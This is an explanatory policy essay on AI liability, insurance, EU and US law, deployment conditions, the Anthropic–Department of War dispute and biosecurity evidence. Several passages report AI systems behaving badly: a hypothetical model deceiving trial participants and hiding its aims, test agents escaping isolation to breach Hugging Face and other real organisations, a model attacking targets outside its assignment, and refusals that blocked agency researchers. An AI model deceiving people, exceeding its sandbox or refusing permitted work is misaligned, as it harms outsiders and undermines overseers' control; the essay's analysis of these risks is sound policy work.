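### Lawsuits or safety rules

A government can also require precautions directly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Shavell (1984) identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

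Liability works well when companies know more than regulators, because it lets companies choose the precautions. AI developers usually know their own models best. But intelligence agencies may know more about who wants to misuse a model, and a regulator that collects incident reports from every company can spot patterns that no single developer sees. Everyone may know very little about rare failures that have never happened.

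The case for regulation is stronger when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns, because the company couldn't pay for all of it. The case is also stronger when the company might escape a lawsuit. A hospital may never learn which model an intruder used, or even that the intruder used one. If only one victim in five can sue successfully, the developer in the example bears 20% of the loss. It won't buy the permissions, because they were worth buying only if it bore more than 40%.

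The administrative costs of liability and regulation depend on the number of companies and accidents. Lawsuits cost money mainly after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. Inspecting every frontier developer is affordable because there are only a few. Inspecting every shop that uses a chatbot would be wasteful, so liability works better for those shops.

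In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one, since regulators know too little and liability is too weak when companies can't pay or nobody sues. For AI, the disagreement is mostly about which should be the main tool. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate properly. The law professor Gabriel Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. His argument is strong for harms that a company can pay for and a victim can prove.

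### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a developer's AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the developer has only $20 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $20 million a year. The developer is *judgment-proof* for the other $80 billion, because a court can't collect money the developer doesn't have.

A safety programme that costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would save society $50 million a year but save the company only $10 million. The company therefore has no financial reason to buy it. Emergency controls that reduced the damage from $100 billion to $30 billion would save the company nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.

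An AI company can run short of money while people are suing it. Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, listing assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million, and hoped to resolve the legal claims against it there, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month on ordinary business, so lawsuits weren't its only problem. Families who settled earlier in the year had an advantage because Google, a much richer company, was also a defendant.

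OpenAI's November valuation was more than 12 times the harm in the example, but it rested mainly on hopes for future profit, which a disaster could wipe out just as victims began to sue. A start-up would be less able to pay, and someone who modifies an open-weight model at home and owns almost nothing would be even less able to.

### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require developers to carry insurance for more than their assets are worth. Full cover for the $100 billion accident would cost at least $100 million a year. If the safety programme halved the risk and the insurer cut the premium by $50 million, the company would save $20 million after paying for the programme.

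The insurer has to be able to check that the programme works, or the discount goes to companies that only claim to be careful. It also needs to estimate the risk. Car insurers can use data from millions of past accidents, but nobody has a claims history for an AI catastrophe. A single flaw in a popular model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, and insurers normally rely on most customers not having losses at the same time. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude harm from generative AI.

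A duty to insure therefore suits moderate losses best. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses, with larger punitive damages for catastrophes that nobody will insure. Weil would increase the required cover as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, according to a summary of his talk in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that owes victims nothing has no losses to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

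### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for harms too large to insure before those harms occur, when a related but smaller accident happens. They would pay through *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation, normally to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would allow these damages without malice.

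Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. Some of them suffer injuries that the developer can afford to compensate. But the deception also shows that the system will pursue its goal by means its developer never wanted, and a more cunning system might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. Ordinary compensation covers the participants' injuries but not that larger risk.

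In the $100 billion example, the company ignores $80 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the same kind of fault also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a minor accident. A court could award punitive damages of $8 billion for that accident, which the company could pay because it has $20 billion. This would add $80 million to its expected yearly cost, bringing the total to the full $100 million.

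The method fails if warning accidents are unlikely, as Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. If the minor accident were as unlikely as the catastrophe, at 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $80 billion, which the company couldn't pay. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead, the award would fall from $8 billion to $800 million. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, although it has let courts consider harm that could have happened.

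Developers might respond by preventing the warning accidents without reducing the larger danger. Halving the number of these accidents would save the company $40 million a year in expected punitive damages, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely. Weil accepted this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the size of an award to depend heavily on how much precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the larger one. That is sensible, but it requires the jury to assess another quantity that experts can barely estimate.

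### Nuclear power and vaccines

Companies can also pay into a common pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor afterwards. With 95 reactors, the two layers provide $15.5 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that amount, Congress decides whether to provide more (NRC, *Nuclear Insurance*).

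This raises far more than the owner of one reactor could pay, and it gives every operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The industry has run a joint inspection body since 1979. But the law limits what operators owe, partly because Congress wanted to attract private investment. The limit recreates the judgment-proof problem for accidents whose damages exceed it. Insurers paid only about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, while Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 23 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

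A similar AI pool would have few members. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each promised to pay $5 billion after an accident, they would raise $30 billion, less than a third of the loss in the example. One accident might also reduce the value of all six companies at once.

The United States created a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market and officials feared shortages. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. People with a suspected injury must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, but the law caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 per person and compensation for a death at the same amount.

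An official table lists injuries that can follow each vaccine within a certain time. If an injury matches the table, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Other claims need evidence and can take years. A separate federal programme covers COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. It had no such table for them at first, and by 2025 it had compensated only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims.

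A fund like this could help victims of common, recognisable AI harms, such as break-ins at small hospitals. But it would do little to make models safer, because a flat tax costs the same per dose however careful the manufacturer is. A levy that rose with each developer's record of incidents would do more, but somebody would have to trace incidents to developers, which a no-fault fund is meant to avoid.

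### European and British law

The European Union has extended strict product liability to AI. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, as Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026) reports. The new rules explicitly cover software and apply to products that reach the market after that date. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

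The directive lets individuals claim for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data used only for work. A patient injured by a defective AI system could claim, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its crashed server. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some open-weight developers may owe nothing under it.

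A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring negligence claims by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume causation in some cases. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses the product rules don't cover therefore still depend on national negligence law.

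Britain is considering changes similar to the EU's product rules. The Law Commission proposes to treat AI systems as products and, in some cases, to presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Law Commission Consults On Proposals For Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026). The Commission's final recommendations are due in late 2027.

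### American cases and the White House review

American law is developing mainly through lawsuits about chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the companies agreed in early 2026 to settle several such cases. Settlements can compensate families, but they don't produce a final ruling on what the law requires.

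OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In another, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from medication. They point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models firmly prohibited reproducing copyrighted text but gave less weight to limits on medical advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that the allegations are unproven. The parents are making a typical design claim, in which plaintiffs try to show that a company knew how to build a safeguard but didn't use it where it mattered.

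In October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force began to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts. Its head, Jay Clayton, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts are unsure how well product liability and anti-hacking laws fit such models, which did not exist when legislators wrote those laws. Anti-hacking law, for instance, usually depends on intent, and a developer may not have intended what its agent did.

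By November the task force was also discussing relief from liability. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to punish companies when AI-driven attacks overwhelm their defences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes 12-month limits on liability, but as a way to get AI companies to report incidents.

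Sparing a hospital that reports an attack encourages useful warnings, but sparing the developer whose agent carried out the attack also weakens the developer's reason to prevent the next one. In either case, a promise from regulators wouldn't by itself stop victims from suing. Senators of both parties have instead called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

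### When nobody can prove the cause

Suppose 60 hospitals suffer break-ins in a normal year, but 100 do in the year after a developer releases its model. The model probably caused about 40 of the 100 break-ins, but no hospital can prove that its own was one of them. American civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Each hospital can show only a 40% chance, so all 100 lose. If 40 hospitals suffered break-ins in a normal year, the chance would be 60%, and the developer could have to pay for all 100.

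Under *proportional liability*, the developer would pay 40% of every hospital's loss in the first case and 60% in the second, so its total payments would match the total harm it caused. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) reviews the arguments for both approaches. Proportional liability still requires a good estimate of what would have happened without the model, which is hard to get when attackers' methods change every few months. It is even harder when attackers can choose between several open-weight models that leave no distinctive traces.

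Liability does little about structural risk, because the causes of the harm are too diffuse for any such calculation. If one laboratory's release pushes its rivals to skimp on testing, and a rival's model later causes an accident, Weil doesn't think a court could or should hold the first laboratory liable.

### When money can't repair the harm

Compensation is inadequate when somebody dies, although it can support the family. It becomes impossible in the cases Weil discusses in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim or pay one, and a lesser catastrophe could destroy the courts. A developer that considered only its future liability would count extinction as no worse than bankruptcy. For those harms, a government has to make developers pay before a disaster, for example through insurance premiums or damages for near misses,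 or have rules that can keep a system from running.

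## What do conditions on deployment achieve?

A rule that can stop a system from running can also let it run under certain conditions. If a hospital wants to use the flaw-finding model, the developer or a regulator can set six main kinds of condition on its use.

| Condition | For the flaw-finding model | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | It may scan only the hospital's own software | Someone gives it another organisation's code |
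| Qualified operator | A trained security engineer must run it | The engineer shares a login |
| Human supervision | The engineer approves each test on a live machine | After 200 harmless requests, the engineer stops reading them |
| Limits on tools and connections | It works on an isolated copy of the network | The isolation has a hole |
| Monitoring after release | The hospital logs what it does and reports crashes | Nobody reads the logs |
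| Power to withdraw | The developer can switch the service off | The hospital has come to depend on it |

Most of these conditions work only if people keep following them. Limits on tools and connections are an exception, because a model with no route to the internet can't attack anyone over it, whatever the engineer asks for. But these limits also make the model less useful, since an isolated copy of a network may lack the flaw that makes the live one vulnerable.

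### One hiring tool under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bases most of its duties on what a system is for. Suppose a public hospital in Lyon buys a tool that reads and ranks nurses' job applications.

The Act bans a few uses outright. If the tool were meant to infer applicants' emotions from a video interview, the hospital couldn't use it, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job candidates.

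A tool that only reads applications is legal, but recruitment is on the Act's list of *high-risk* uses. A seller can avoid that classification if its system does only a narrow task, such as converting CVs to a common format. Systems that profile people, which means using their personal data to evaluate them automatically, don't qualify for this exemption. A tool that ranks nurses by how well they are likely to perform is therefore high-risk.

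The company that sells the tool then has to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them, examine its training data for bias, and design the tool to keep logs and let a person overrule it. The Act doesn't require an outside inspector for hiring tools, so the company checks its own compliance before the sale. It must also register the tool in an EU database. After the sale, the company must track how the tool performs, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw the tool if it breaks the rules.

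The hospital has duties too. It must follow the seller's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and assign supervision to somebody with the training and authority to overrule the tool. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool, and a rejected nurse can ask what part the tool played in the decision. Because it is a public body, the hospital must also assess how the tool could affect applicants' fundamental rights before first using it.

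None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. The ban on workplace emotion recognition has applied since February 2025.

Some early evidence comes from New York City, which since 2023 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The European exemption for narrow tasks also starts with the seller's own assessment, so regulators could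 have the same difficulty telling exempt systems from those whose sellers are evading the rules.

Human supervision may also achieve less than the Act's wording suggests. If 400 nurses apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications the tool ranks highest, she can overrule the tool about any of those 20, but she never sees the other 380. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't supervise as the policies expect. If the recruiter also read a random sample of the rejected applications, she would at least see what kinds of nurse the tool was missing.

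### Models without a fixed purpose

A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme well. The hospital could paste the same 400 applications into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a ranking. The chatbot's developer didn't build it for hiring and may not know that anyone is using it that way.

The Act deals with this partly by shifting duties to whoever chose the use. An organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can count as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the seller's obligations. But the hospital can't examine the system's training data, and a recruiter may not realise that using a chatbot for hiring, even for a few minutes, has made her employer an AI provider.

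A separate chapter of the Act therefore regulates the models themselves, a division Hurel and colleagues also note. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, give other companies the information they need to build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

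These duties apply to a model in every product that contains it, including for uses that no one listed in advance. But a fixed computing threshold becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years, well below the threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only if it notices them.

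### Cars with a defined operating area

Driverless taxis from the American company Waymo show what a system can do within narrow limits. The vehicles are designed for particular streets, speeds and weather, conditions that engineers call their *operational design domain*. Waymo opens service in one area at a time, and in California it needs permits from two state agencies to carry paying passengers.

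Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025. They compared the crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers.

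Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, although they took their crash data from reports that companies must file with a federal regulator. The human crash rate is less certain, because drivers don't report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The distance is also too short for a reliable comparison of death rates. At the American average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, 56.7 million miles of driving would lead to about 0.7 deaths. A fleet would have to drive nearly 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below that average.

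The result also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove, mostly city streets in places with little snow. The taxi service stays in those conditions, so this limit doesn't weaken the case for it, but the result would be a poor argument for allowing the same cars on icy mountain roads.

Limiting a system to a defined area doesn't prevent every unexpected failure there. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software. The cars were inside their operating area, and monitoring by people outside the company exposed the fault.

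Regulators used a stronger power against Waymo's rival Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the crash. Passengers could take another taxi, so the suspension did little harm to the public. Suspending a system that a hospital needed to treat patients would be much harder.

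### Medicines with conditions attached

Medicines regulators have more experience with conditions that change over time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricts who may prescribe, dispense or receive some drugs. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, decades after the drug had caused birth defects around the world. It required, and still requires, doctors, pharmacies and patients to register and women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests.

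The FDA has lifted the conditions on clozapine, an antipsychotic for people whom other drugs don't help. Clozapine can destroy so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection becomes fatal, and it killed eight patients in Finland in 1975. When the FDA approved the drug in 1989, it required regular blood tests, and patients couldn't get their tablets without a result. Later versions of the scheme required pharmacists to check a central registry each time they dispensed the drug.

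By the 2020s, many psychiatrists thought the scheme was doing more harm than good. The risk is highest in the first few months, but patients who had taken clozapine safely for years could still lose their supply because of a missing form. Some doctors avoided prescribing the drug. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the registry was no longer necessary for safe use. The FDA dropped the registry in 2025 but continued to recommend the blood tests.

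The FDA could lift the condition because decades of use had shown when the danger occurs and doctors had learned to look for it. The registry lasted 35 years in some form, which was probably too long. A death from clozapine would have been more visible than the patients who never received it, so the agency had more reason to fear lifting the condition too early than too late.

Removing a product can take a long time as well. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births, in 2011 on limited evidence, on condition that its maker run a further trial. The results, reported in 2019, showed that the drug didn't work. The manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw it, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. Several generations of AI models would come out in four years. A regulator that approves a product on condition that more evidence follows could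 make the approval expire automatically, so that the company has to justify keeping the product on the market.

### A contract with a powerful customer

Developers can write conditions into their contracts without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic did this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. This led to the most prominent legal dispute so far over who sets the terms for using an AI system.

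The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. A monitor scored the risk of each request, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

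In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that existing law didn't yet adequately cover the surveillance that AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

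Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

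The two courts that heard the case reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does a risk require bad intent by the supplier? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation lawful? | No, and it punished Anthropic for its speech | Yes, by two votes to one |

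The California judge found that the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access the model after delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only its distrust of a company that had criticised it in public. The court also noted that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security, days before calling it a danger.

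The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

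The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. They happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. They also came from safeguards in the model, whereas the disputed terms were only written conditions and couldn't have stopped an operation. However, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory change it through updates.

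Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more general case for the department. He argues that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool, and that an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Seventeen former national security officials opposed the department in a brief reported by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that developers would stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation.

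Both sides accept that the department may choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. If those suppliers accept all lawful uses, Anthropic's terms keep only Claude out of autonomous weapons. A law could bind every supplier and the department, but Congress would have to pass it.

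On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed three similar rulings for the government since 2018. Until Anthropic wins, federal contractors that rely on its models face legal risk and may have to remove them.

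### When the isolation fails

In several incidents in 2026, the technical limits failed instead. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their cyber abilities. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in tests going back to April, because the test environments were misconfigured. Harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 outside systems.

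Testers want a model to attack things in this kind of exercise. On a sealed copy of a network, a successful break-in hurts nobody, and the developer learns what the model can do. If the copy has a working connection to the outside, the same behaviour harms real victims. In September, AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All of those targets were simulated, so the finding was a warning and nobody was harmed.

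Incidents depend on the model as well as the setting, because a more restrained model wouldn't exploit a failure in its isolation. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests a year, the isolation fails in one test out of 1,000, and the model attacks an outside system in 5% of those cases. That makes five incidents a year. Halving either rate would leave two or three. But a single mistake in a shared environment can expose hundreds of agents at once, and agents that can exchange messages may also act together.

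A developer's own tests seem the easiest place to enforce conditions, since the same company owns the model, writes the rules and employs the operators. The incidents therefore suggest that enforcement may be even harder where the developer has less control, such as on a customer's network. They also show why someone needs to check that a written condition is being followed. Both companies paused some training afterwards, but outsiders had already been harmed.

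### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord of 29 September responds partly to such breaches. Crowell & Moring lists four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and any attempt to get into systems without permission;
- an internal team that checks the monitoring and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work;
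- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The accord applies during training as well as deployment, which includes the stage at which the July incidents happened. It doesn't cover what customers do with a model, and it doesn't list any purposes for which companies can't sell one.

At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on dates for some of these steps, which CNA reported.

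| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if nobody has inspected its test environments yet. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. The accord leaves open whether its commitments should become law "over time". Until they do, the accord gives nobody the power to make a company fix a problem an auditor finds, such as agents that still have a working route to the internet.

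## Which family suits which kind of risk?

Sealing off a test network can keep a model from attacking outside computers, but it does nothing for a translator who loses her job to AI. Five questions about a risk help narrow down which measures are worth trying.

### Five tests

1. Can anyone tell dangerous users from legitimate ones? If so, an access restriction can keep attackers out without shutting out defenders. The request alone often isn't enough. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model asked for a persuasive email can't know whether the user works in marketing or wants to steal passwords.
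2. Can people build and install a defence within the catch-up time, before attackers can get the capability from an unrestricted source? If so, sequencing can prevent much of the harm. If not, some people will be exposed however well the restriction works at first.
3. Does the danger depend on the setting? A model that drafts a hospital's letters can do much less damage than the same model setting drug doses. Conditions on deployment help if someone can enforce them where the danger is.
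4. Can victims trace the harm to somebody who can pay for it? If so, liability compensates them and rewards care. It works badly when nobody can prove the cause or the responsible company is judgment-proof.
5. Is the harm reversible? Older industries became safer partly by learning from accidents, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, but nobody can learn this way from a harm that is global or permanent. Precautions then have to come first, even if the evidence is thin.

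In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) similarly think that restricting capabilities is justified when other measures aren't enough, the possible harm is great, and the restriction can be targeted. The last condition matters because a poorly targeted restriction may prevent more legitimate use than misuse. If a filter on virology questions stops one would-be terrorist and 50,000 students, its value depends on how likely the terrorist was to succeed and what the students lost.

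The table applies the tests to the three kinds of risk.

| Family | Misuse | Malfunction | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | Strong if vetting works and attackers have no equivalent model | Weak, because honest users get the same errors, though requiring trained users helps | Mixed, because fewer competitors may ease a race but those who keep access gain power |
| Sequencing | Strong if defenders can install protection before attackers catch up | Useful, because a small early release exposes faults before many people depend on the system | Useful if rivals slow down too, because laws and institutions get time to adjust |
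| Distribution | Helps victims recover, but attackers rarely pay and victims often can't prove which model was involved | Strong for ordinary losses, because the company responsible is usually known | Strong for lost income, but money can't undo a war or restore lost freedoms |
| Deployment context | Useful on a hosted model, but useless against someone running their own copy | Strong, because limits and human checks can stop an error from doing damage | Weak if competitors can ignore the conditions, stronger if a law binds everyone |

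These ratings are judgements about typical cases. The misuse column in particular covers attacks that differ greatly in how far their harm can be undone. For example, a hospital can restore stolen records from a backup but can't recall a virus once it has spread.

### Biological weapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that some AI systems already outperform experts on tests of virology knowledge. They fear that step-by-step advice could let a small group do what once required specialists. But a written test doesn't show whether a beginner can carry out the advice in a laboratory.

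Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that laboratories work with routinely.

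The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect with so few successes. In an analysis they added later, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further on average, and for 21 of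 the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

Novices often got the wrong DNA sequences and materials from the models, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

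The trial may overstate how much AI would help a real attacker, because the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials. It may also understate the help, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Models have also improved since mid-2025. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a well-funded group with trained staff can recognise bad advice and use good advice. But it is a developer's assessment of its own model, and it doesn't measure how much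 a 2026 model would help a beginner in the lab.

### Restricting models or materials

Whether to restrict models or materials first depends partly on how much a model adds to an attacker's chances. Suppose that over many years 100 people try to make a dangerous virus, and two would succeed using only the internet. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, 2.8 succeed. Withholding the model from all of them would prevent 0.8 attacks. Screening DNA orders would prevent about 2.2 if it stopped 80% of attempts, regardless of where the attackers got their advice. With these numbers, withholding the model would prevent more attacks only if the model made success more than five times as likely.

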